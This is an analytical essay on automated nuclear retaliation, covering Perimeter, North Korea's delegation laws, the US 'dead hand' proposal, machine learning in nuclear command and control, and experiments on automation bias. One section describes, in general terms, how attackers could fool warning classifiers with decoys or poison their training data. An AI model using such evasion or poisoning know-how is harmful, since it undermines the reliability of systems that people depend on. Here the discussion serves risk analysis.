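Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the captains of the four missile submarines, with instructions on retaliation, and each captain's copy stays in a safe on board. The navy destroys the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so their contents remain secret. The options usually reported are to retaliate, hold fire, use the captain's own judgement, or put the submarine under an ally's command.

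A British prime minister can write the letter of last resort without a seven-minute deadline, but has to write it without knowing who would attack or why. The submarine captain has to work out whether the government has been destroyed or the radio has failed. He has time to do this because his submarine is hidden, so Britain has little need for a machine to make the judgement quickly.

### How Perimeter works

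The Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on land-based missiles, and its leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, so they had a system called Perimeter built to retaliate. Much of the public information about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet missile forces assigned to perfect the troubled, "partially automatic" system. It went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Bruce Blair also interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it, and US officials corroborated key details.

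1. Someone at the top switches the system on in a crisis. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, describes a "fail deadly" message from the General Staff, the highest military body, to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, according to a magazine article excerpted in Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009).
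3. If the sensors find signs of an explosion, the system tests its lines to the General Staff. If they still work, it stays dormant, according to Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, an extract from a book on artificial intelligence.
4. Three or four duty officers in a buried concrete globe go through a checklist. An interview that Daily Kos (2009) reproduced gives three conditions: the switch is on, communications with the leadership have stopped, and there is seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three hold, the officers may launch.
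5. A buried antenna sends the order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These take off automatically and fly for about 30 minutes over the missile fields, broadcasting the signal to fire. Missiles in silos and on trucks then launch without any action by their own crews.

Blair reports a test of the last step on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order to a long-range missile in its silo, and the missile launched towards Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual.

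A single event can meet both the second and third conditions. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident near Moscow, it could have both set off the sensors and cut the lines. The switch is the independent safeguard, but it protects only while it is off. In a crisis, when the switch would be on, accidents are also more likely because crews are moving and arming weapons.

### Whether Perimeter was ever fully automatic

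Soviet designers drew up a system in which computers would have ordered retaliation "without human control", according to a book by the Washington Post journalist David Hoffman, quoted in The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*. Military chiefs worried that human operators might have pangs of conscience, according to Kirkus Reviews. But the Soviets reconsidered and built a semi-automatic system that left the choice to the duty officers, as David E. Hoffman's *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* explains. People use the name "Dead Hand" for both designs.

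Two other accounts give people a smaller role. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. Ellsberg claimed that the Soviets had deployed automatic launch and that it was still in place. *Key points from The Dead Hand, David E. Hoffman*, a set of reader's notes, points out that this conflicts with Hoffman's account.

Blair and Hoffman agree that there were people in the bunker but differ on whether those people were making decisions or only operating equipment. The difference may have been small in practice. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, asked Yarynich what he would do if he were alone there, and Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." An officer certain to follow the checklist would have added no more protection than a relay. If he might refuse, the system was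 not fully automatic, but its designers could not count on him either.

Perimeter, as built, probably had a person involved at one step and ran automatically after that. The evidence for this comes from few witnesses. Hoffman and Thompson both interviewed Yarynich, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent reports would be.

Even less is known about the system today. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still modernizing it and kept it on combat alert. In 2009, Thompson told ABC News (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*) that it was in place but on lower alert, and Yarynich said engineers were continually upgrading it. Outsiders do not know whether those upgrades changed what the duty crew does.

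### What North Korea means by "automatically"

North Korea has good reason to fear decapitation, since South Korea openly plans precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and leadership. In September 2022 North Korea passed a law providing that if an attack endangers the nuclear command system, a strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a warning that killing Kim Jong Un would not remove the nuclear threat.

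People would probably carry out the "automatic" retaliation in North Korea's law, although the wording suggests a machine. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) notes that the law also provides for a command organization, appointed by Kim, to assist him from the decision through to its execution. "Automatic" most likely means that officers would carry out an order prepared in advance, against assigned targets, without reconsidering it. That suits a one-man regime, because Kim does not have to name a deputy who might become a rival. It also leaves North Korea with a single point of failure, and the law may not deter enemies who doubt that the prepared order would get through.

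North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026. Article 89 says Kim "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the command organization, according to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). Several news reports, including *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* (Sinkewicz, 2026), described this as a requirement to retaliate if someone assassinated Kim. The translated article gives Kim the option to delegate but does not require retaliation, and the word "automatically" comes from the 2022 law. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reported that North Korea itself put the text online only in November.

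Analysts disagree about how much has changed. The Institute for the Study of War calls this North Korea's first mention of delegation and connects it to the spread of its weapons across mobile launchers, which might lose contact with Pyongyang in a war. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says it very probably puts in writing plans that have existed for years. Bulin suggests a more immediate cause, the killing of Khamenei a few weeks earlier, but the 2022 law shows that North Korea already feared such an attack.

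The difference between the two texts would matter most if a report of Kim's death were false, because an officer with delegated authority could wait and check, while orders to fire automatically would not allow this, at least as written. Nobody outside North Korea knows which instruction its commanders have.

### Why a leader might give up the choice

All these arrangements address the problem that an attack could kill the leaders who would order retaliation. A leader who survives might also choose not to retaliate, because retaliating cannot save a country that has already been destroyed and would kill millions more people. An enemy who expects this might attack. The threat of retaliation would be more convincing if the leader had no choice.

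*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) traces this argument to the economist Thomas Schelling. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other has to swerve. Schelling also saw that a threat could work even if it was not certain to be carried out. If two climbers are roped together, neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, so that both might fall unless the other gives in. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

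*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), an extract from a 1960 book, describes an extreme form of automatic retaliation. Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined a device able to destroy all human life, buried deep underground and wired to a computer. If the computer's sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States, it would set off the device. Barring coding errors, this seemed the ideal deterrent to a direct attack, since no Soviet leader could hope to survive one. Kahn then asked what would happen if the machine also enforced a list of lesser Soviet offences. The Soviet Union would build its own machine with its own list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side to have such a machine.

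Kahn rejected the machine because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. He had worried that some colonel would take up the idea as a project, but was surprised to find that everyone thought it unacceptable.

A little algebra shows when giving up the choice helps. Let *p* be the chance of a nuclear strike if the adversary crosses the line, and *q* the chance if it does not, because machines and people make mistakes. Let *G* be what the adversary gains by crossing and *L* what it loses in a strike. Crossing is worth *G* − *pL* to the adversary, and holding back is worth −*qL*, so it holds back only if:

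(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *G*

Deterrence depends on the difference between the two chances, *p* − *q*. If the adversary would lose five times as much from retaliation as it would gain by attacking, the difference has to exceed 20%. This ratio and the other numbers are invented.

| Who controls the launch | *p* | *q* | *p* − *q* | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hesitant leader | 10% | 1% | 9% | Crosses |
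| A reliable machine | 60% | 5% | 55% | Holds back |
| An erratic machine | 60% | 45% | 15% | Crosses |

The erratic machine would retaliate as readily as the reliable one, but under it the adversary gains too little safety by behaving well. Even with the reliable machine, an accidental strike is five times as likely as it was under the leader.

The adversary can respond only to the *p* it believes in. A secret machine leaves that belief unchanged but carries the same risk of accident. The joke in the film *Dr. Strangelove* is that the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet announced it. The real Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret too. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), attributes the secrecy to Soviet habit and to fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system.

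His third reason is that they built it partly "to deter themselves". Instead of deciding within minutes, a Soviet leader who received a warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning was true. If it was false, there would be no explosions and Perimeter would launch nothing. This gave the leader time instead of taking the decision away from him, and Perimeter did not need to be public to do it. No one knows whether it would have calmed anyone in a real crisis, and the idea rests mainly on Thompson's interviews. But it is a better argument for Perimeter than deterrence is, since a secret machine could hardly have deterred Washington.

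### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave too little time to respond, and that a first strike might disable American command and control before a president could act. They have since repeated the argument in a second article.

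Many writers on automation oppose letting a computer system order retaliation. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who favour AI for many other nuclear tasks, wrote in 2021 that accountable humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other writers object that nobody has enough real data on nuclear attacks to train such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it mostly data that confirmed their suspicions, and its results contributed to a war scare in 1983.

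An enemy might also break into the system. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran war games with officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the other side's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions, but the proposed system could not do so if it were meant to launch on warning, and it would have to rely on warning equipment that has raised false alarms. If it did wait, it would add little to what surviving submarines and commanders with pre-delegated authority could do. Lowther and McGiffin are right that decapitation is a real danger, but tougher communications and more survivable command posts would reduce it while still leaving people a chance to notice a mistake. Blair, writing about both countries' systems in 1993, wanted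 to go further by revoking any pre-delegation and separating warheads from missiles so that no one could launch in a hurry.

### Testing automated threats on voters and politicians

Lowther and McGiffin were thinking of defence, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that an aggressor could use the same technology to protect a conquest. Their evidence comes from three survey experiments in their 2025 paper.

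Every participant read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO, in vague terms, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Participants then read an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In one version, people would carry out the threat. In the other, Putin had announced that artificial intelligence would do so automatically when Russia's sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft, and Western intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. Members of the public saw one version, and the members of Parliament (MPs) saw both in random order.

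Explicit threats worked better than vague ones. In the first study, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the vague warning, compared with 56% for an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. Automation had a less consistent effect.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia carries out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived chance of an accidental strike |
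|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the UK public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher if automated | 20% strongly opposed defying it if automated, 10.9% if not | Over 13 points higher if automated |
| About 1,060 members of the UK public, February 2024 | Higher if automated | No significant difference | Higher if automated |
| 117 UK MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% and 38.5%) | Support for defying it about 9 points lower if automated | No significant difference (28.2% and 26.3%) |

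The 2026 article summarizes this as showing that automated threats are more credible and make people more willing to back down. The MPs, who are the closest to real decision-makers, were more willing to back down but did not find automated threats more credible. The 9-point difference is a net change of about ten people, or 0.18 on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought that such a strange threat would be easier to cite as a reason for backing down.

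The accident figures make the results harder to explain by Schelling's logic. In the first study, automation raised *p*, the perceived chance of a strike if NATO crossed the line, by about 12 points, but it raised *q*, the perceived chance if NATO did not, by about 13. The difference therefore did not grow. Among the MPs, the difference was about 12 points without automation and 11 with it. A participant who weighed risks as in the formula would have had no new reason to back down. Participants may instead have wanted to avoid a frightening machine. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of accidents could help the aggressor, but backing down would not remove the danger of an accident while the system stayed on.

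The wording may also matter. Participants in the first study were told that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second study omitted that sentence because a real system might have an override, and automation no longer had a significant effect on willingness to back down. The difference could be due to chance, but the theory also predicts it, because an automated threat is less convincing if someone might be able to override it.

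Surveys like these can show how people respond to a described threat, and random assignment makes it fairly certain that the description caused the difference. They are weaker evidence about leaders, because an MP answering a questionnaire doesn't have to consult allies, weigh disagreement from intelligence officers or take responsibility for the result. Elites and the public usually respond alike in experiments, but earlier research has found unusually large gaps between them on nuclear questions, and the MPs' answers here fit that pattern. The scenario also assumed that the machine existed and was switched on, but a real prime minister would most want to know whether that was true. Russia could announce an automatic system without building one, and NATO would have no easy way to tell.

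The experiments also placed participants only on the side being threatened, so they don't show whether any leader would hand the decision to a machine. The best evidence on that question is historical. Soviet leaders feared decapitation enough to build Perimeter, but they considered a fully automatic design and rejected it.

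## Where machine learning enters the system and how it can fail

Most military interest in machine learning concerns work done well before a launch order. In a nuclear command system, a program trained on example data might recognise a missile's heat, draft a strike option or predict when a radio will break down. Almost all public evidence about such uses is American.

### Uses by function

Today's warning software follows rules that engineers wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) counts such software as artificial intelligence, and so describes AI as having been part of nuclear operations for decades. According to Agahi, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other proposed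 programs would compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier ones, or look for the odd readings that a failing sensor produces. Operators would have fewer false tracks to handle.

Fusion software combines many sources into one picture. NORAD's Pathfinder program draws on more than 300 military, government and commercial sensors whose data used to stay in separate systems. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would link satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Admiral Correll, the head of Strategic Command, also wants missile warning to use sensors from outside the traditional network, according to his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*).

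A planning program would take in the state of the forces, intelligence about targets and the President's aim, and produce draft options. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said in 2024 that he would like to promise a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Conventional forces are further ahead in using AI. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used it to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets.

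Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command imagines communications software that picks the fastest and safest route for a launch order. He said in 2025 that signals might be travelling along a hundred paths, some of them compromised, and that no human operator could work out which to trust. Hays warns that automatic rerouting could accidentally leave out someone who should have received the message, which would shift authority without anyone deciding to.

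Cyber-defence software learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. Maintenance software learns from equipment records which parts are likely to fail, so technicians can replace them beforehand. Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among existing uses, while Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force described it in 2025 as something AI could do.

In the table, a use is "documented" if a public source describes it as under way, "planned" if officials are developing it or have said they want it, and "inferred" if outside analysts expect or propose it.

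| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Heat and radar readings | An estimate of whether an object is a missile; alerts about faulty sensors | Planned |
| Intelligence fusion | Data from many sensors and agencies | One picture of possible threats | Documented at NORAD |
| Planning and targeting | State of the forces, target data, the President's aim | Draft strike options | Planned for nuclear forces; documented in conventional war |
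| Predicting an enemy's reaction | Leaders' profiles, aims and forces | Probabilities of each response | Inferred |
| Communications routing | Condition of each link | A route for the message | Planned in outline, with no known programme |
| Cyber defence | Network traffic | Alerts and blocked connections | Documented, with little detail |
| Maintenance | Equipment records | Predicted breakdowns | Documented, though an official called it a future use |

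### How far integration has gone

In 2025, the American general Neuman said AI had to be part of the next generation of NC3. Cotton, another American general, told the Senate that year that Strategic Command would use AI to speed up human decisions, and saw a chance to bring it into the "nuclear systems architecture". Both described something very like an intention to put AI directly into NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Shanahan nonetheless wrote later that year, in September, that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to do so.

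Shanahan quoted Cotton's testimony in the same article, so he probably meant something narrower than he wrote. Hays makes the more defensible claim that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. Thirty specialists who met in Washington in February 2025 broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of the system, mainly early warning and signals processing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). They were referring mostly to rule-based software. They thought the government was probably exploring machine learning, but could not tell whether it was considering programs that generate text.

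In 2026, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier, told War on the Rocks that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though work on NC3 cybersecurity continued. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a March 2026 interview with two former US officials, describes AI as starting to "creep into" nuclear command and early warning. That August, Correll said the Pentagon was modernizing NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, but Salem's account in *STRATCOM* lists these as separate efforts.

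American officials intend to use machine learning around nuclear command and probably inside parts of it. But the best-described working example is Pathfinder, which gives NORAD a picture of threats and has no part in ordering a strike. Adoption is also slow because much of the American system is too old to run modern AI. There is even less evidence about other countries. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that many nuclear-armed states have explored AI for early warning, but finds no direct link yet between AI and Chinese or Indian moves towards launch on warning.

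### The case for using it

American officers argue for AI mainly on the grounds of speed and data volume. Sensors collect more data than people can examine, and Cotton complained that without AI, terabytes of it would "hit the floor". Neuman thinks a military that ignores AI will lose.

The largest benefit might be fewer false alarms for officers to catch. In the earlier worked example, the satellites gave a false alarm about once every two years, and a peacetime alarm had a 1% chance of being real. Suppose machine learning cut false alarms tenfold without missing any more attacks. False alarms would then come about once every 19 years, and the chance that an alarm was real would rise to 9%. For alarms confirmed by an independent radar, that chance would rise from 91% to 99%.

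Better software could also give leaders more time. Hays thinks clearer warning data would allow longer conferences with more advisers. On Blair's timeline, bringing in the president two minutes sooner would leave nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven. Faster planning could matter even more, because a president in a short crisis now has to pick a prepared option or do nothing. Some of the specialists in Washington feared that quick analysis would instead encourage quick decisions. They also noted that a government can gain time without AI. Giving up the option to launch on warning, for instance, would give leaders far more than two extra minutes.

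Machine learning could help with cyber defence because intruders can move through a network faster than people can follow. The specialists also expected states to use AI for hacking. Correll told the Senate that overall confidence in NC3 remained high, helped by two years of dedicated spending on cybersecurity, but that security could not be an afterthought in the new systems. Attempted intrusions are common, so engineers have real examples for training and testing the software. The main danger is that the software might mistake a genuine message for an intrusion and block it.

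In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that the Pentagon should use AI to model how Chinese leaders would react to American strikes. Planners could use the model to see how far they might push a conventional war before China used nuclear weapons, or which nuclear response was most likely to end the fighting. People would still decide, and the model would be one of several inputs. Since nuclear strategy is largely about anticipating an enemy in situations that have hardly ever occurred, he thinks it would be irresponsible to refuse a tool that predicts better than people do.

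This argument is serious because somebody has to make the prediction anyway. A president who orders a strike on a Chinese naval base is relying on someone's guess about what China will do next. Using a model would at least require writing down the assumptions behind the guess, and advisers could then change them and see how the prediction changed. But it is hard to find out whether the model predicts better than people.

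### Training without real attacks

Machine learning needs examples. Satellites have recorded thousands of missile launches, so a program can learn what a launch looks like, but it has no examples of a nuclear missile attack because there has never been one. Su and colleagues point out that even nuclear crises are too rare to train a model on. Machine learning is therefore much better suited to detecting launches, which warning systems already do fairly well, than to judging what a launch means.

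Engineers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. A model may also learn quirks of the simulator, such as overly regular background noise, and score well for reasons that would not apply in a real attack. A real attack would likely include jamming, and Correll told the Senate that the Pentagon lacked adequate simulations for testing electronic warfare. Shanahan adds that no existing simulation can capture the whole of NC3 in a real crisis.

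Unfamiliar inputs cause a related failure. A typical classifier has a fixed list of labels and assigns one to every input, even if none fits. If the radar in Greenland had used a classifier with labels for missiles, aircraft, satellites and meteors, it would have labeled the rising moon as one of those. Engineers can add a test that flags inputs unlike anything in the training data. But a real attack might also look unfamiliar, so a program that ignored every flagged input could miss it.

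### Deliberate deception

An attacker can target a model through its inputs or its training data. A classifier in effect draws a boundary between readings it labels as missiles and readings it does not. An attacker who works out where the boundary lies can design a flight path or a decoy that produces readings on the wrong side of it. Tampering with the training data, known as data poisoning, moves the boundary.

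Su and colleagues worry about hackers who alter the data, but an opponent might not need to break in. Much of what the United States knows about how Russian missiles look in flight comes from watching Russian tests, and Russia could in principle make its tests look different from a real attack.

Neuman accepts that nobody can tell whether the output is right if the data are corrupt, and concludes that a human must stay in the loop. Keeping a human there helps only if that person can check the output against another source.

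### When 99% does not mean 99%

A model's confidence is well calibrated if events it scores at 90% turn out to be real 90% of the time. Ordinary training methods can prevent this. Suppose engineers train a warning model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, so that it has enough of both to learn from. A score of 99% then means an attack is 99 times as likely as a harmless event, but only if the two are equally common. In the earlier example, the chance of an attack in any ten-minute window was 1 in 10 million. By Bayes' rule, a score of 99% in that window would mean the chance of an attack is about 1 in 100,000.

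Engineers know how to make this correction. To make it they need the true frequency of nuclear attacks, which nobody knows.

Peters's proposal has a similar weakness. He describes a model's hypothetical forecast of China's response if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The forecast gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response and a 12% chance of nuclear use, made up of 10% for a strike on Guam and 2% for one on Hawaii. Analysts would need to observe about 400 comparable crises to have a good chance of telling whether the true figure for nuclear use was 12% or 8%, and almost none have occurred. Human planners' estimates are just as hard to check, so this is no reason to trust planners more. But a president should not choose one option over another because a model's estimate of its risk is a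 few percentage points lower.

Large language models can fail in another way. They generate text by predicting likely continuations, whether or not the result is true, so a model that summarises satellite reports might add a missile unit that no report mentioned, in the same confident tone as the rest. Shanahan judged in 2025 that these models were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. They have improved a great deal since then, but nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so even a better model has no example to learn from. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* summarises a *Foreign Affairs* essay in which Erin Dumbacher argues that people should keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent such fabrications.

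### What testing can show

Engineers usually establish reliability by counting failures in tests. As in the earlier calculation about officers who caught every false alarm, a failure rate of up to roughly 3/*n* is still plausible after a large number *n* of independent tests without a failure. This method works for false alarms, but it is slow. To show that the improved satellites give no more than 1 false alarm in a million ten-minute windows, engineers would need about 3 million windows without one, which would take 57 years. They could save time by running the software on archived data, but that data comes mostly from peacetime and from older satellites.

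The method cannot estimate how often a model would miss a real attack. The record contains no real attacks, so it is consistent with a model that would detect every attack and with one that would detect none.

Simulated attacks improve on this only as far as they resemble real ones. Suppose a model detects all of 10,000 simulated attacks. Its miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 0.03%. Now suppose, using invented figures, that a real attack has a 10% chance of differing in some important way and that the model would miss half of such attacks. Its overall miss rate for real attacks would be about 5%, and testing it on a million more simulated attacks would hardly change that. Simulations cannot measure the 10% figure, which matters most here.

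Like machine learning models, human officers and the existing software have never been tested in a real attack. Engineers can inspect the existing software's written rules, but they cannot yet reliably determine how a large model reaches its output.

### Influence from outside NC3

Machine learning could influence a nuclear decision even if a government kept it out of NC3 entirely. Suppose an intelligence agency's program examines satellite images and reports that missile launchers have probably left their base. An analyst combines this with other reports and writes that the enemy is likely to be dispersing its forces. The assessment goes to Strategic Command, which relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. An officer then tells the President that the enemy is dispersing its missiles. Each summary is shorter than the one before,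 and the program's part in it is easy to leave out.

A machine learning program outside the warning system could matter as much as one inside it if it changes how likely leaders think an attack is before any alarm sounds. Their interpretation of an alarm depends on that earlier estimate as much as on the sensors.

One program's output can also reach a leader by two routes and look like two pieces of evidence. Suppose a president thinks there is a 1% chance that an enemy is preparing to attack, and a report then multiplies the odds by ten. The chance rises to about 9%. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise it to about 50%. If both reports repeated the same output, the chance should stay at about 9%, but a president who didn't know they shared a source would put it at about 50%.

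Companies already sell predictions for this kind of use. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US Air Force awarded Rhombus Power a $200 million contract for AI to support strategic decisions. Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and about 78% were accurate. That figure means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. A program that forecast every morning that North Korea would not launch a missile would be right on most days but would miss every launch.

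The magazine is concerned that commanders might rely on such predictions to destroy missiles before an enemy fires them, an approach known as "left of launch". Rhombus officials reply that their software has already helped to calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that looked like preparation for nuclear use but was not.

Other errors could reach a leader more directly. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. Dumbacher fears that a better fake could persuade a leader that an enemy was about to attack. During the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI-aided assessments without properly checking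 the intelligence behind them.

Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. Analysts could easily disclose their own use of a language model, but it would be much harder for them to comply if the model's output had entered several reports earlier, in another agency's work. The Pentagon gave its staff a general platform of AI tools, GenAI.mil, in December 2025, so model output could now enter reports in many more places.

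### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

AI could also put pressure on a leader whose own command system does not use it. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, but machine learning might make this easier by searching far more data than people could. Software can scan satellite images for the shape of a launcher or look for faint patterns in recordings from many underwater sensors.

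An attacker has to keep track of a mobile launcher after finding it, because a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour would be 20 kilometres away by the time a missile with a 30-minute flight arrived. The attacker also has to find nearly all of the launchers. If a state has 100 of them and the attacker has a 95% chance of tracking each one, independently of the others, 5 would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.6%. If the chance of tracking each one rose to 99%, the chance of destroying them all would be 37%.

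There are fewer submarines, so they are more vulnerable to a breakthrough in detection. With four at sea and an independent 90% chance of finding each, an enemy would find all four about 66% of the time. But a new method that worked equally well on every submarine might find all of them or none.

Leaders may respond to this possibility long before it becomes real. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which argued for mobile land-based missiles because AI and better sensors might expose submarines. They also cite researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who wrote that China and Russia increasingly feared American technology for tracking mobile launchers. The laboratory thus proposed guarding against AI with a kind of weapon that Chinese analysts already think AI could find.

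A government that fears its forces are vulnerable can hide them better, build more of them or plan to fire them sooner. Su and colleagues list launch on warning among the likely responses, and of these it makes a false alarm most dangerous. Shanahan sees the greatest danger where a state combines AI tracking of an enemy's forces with more automation of its own decisions, because each side would then have more reason to strike first in a crisis.

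India and Pakistan have much less time to assess an incoming missile than the United States and Russia. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, which use AI in their guidance, and one of the strikes hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong reason to use AI to respond faster. But even with AI, a leader could not deliberate in 30 seconds, so Pakistan would have to either act on the software's assessment or wait for the missile to land.

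## How people use a machine's advice

An officer who has only minutes to judge a warning can make two opposite mistakes with a machine's assessment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It includes acting on a false alert and overlooking a problem because no alert sounded. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An officer who dismissed every alert would never act on a false one, but would also dismiss the warning of a real attack.

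### West Point cadets and the general public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) provide what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university.

Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether to present the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether to call it thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right. The main results come from the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

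| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and West Point's teaching about AI may explain this. But the cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians' practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. When the researchers controlled for practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it, the cadets still did better, and none of those factors predicted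 who would follow wrong advice. Something else must have helped the cadets, possibly their training, the way West Point selects them, or the spread of AI tools in the three years between the surveys.

The figures for rejecting right advice are less reliable. According to the paper, the analysis covers rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions had an AI adviser, so there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the cadet. If the researchers counted keeping a right answer in those rounds as rejecting advice, they greatly overstated algorithm aversion.

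The cadets' task somewhat resembles that of a junior operator deciding whether a radar track is a missile. It is very different from a general assessing an attack or a president choosing a response. The cadets worked alone, could not ask for more information, and had only a small amount of course credit at stake.

### The earlier nine-country experiment

The civilians' answers came from an earlier study that used the same task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. They scored each person's background in AI based on knowledge, familiarity and experience. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little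 knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

However, the advice was as likely to be right as wrong, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Three-quarters of participants also scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the fall among the highest scorers depends on relatively few people. If the pattern is real and also holds in governments, the easiest people to mislead would be those who have used AI a little, who probably include many senior advisers.

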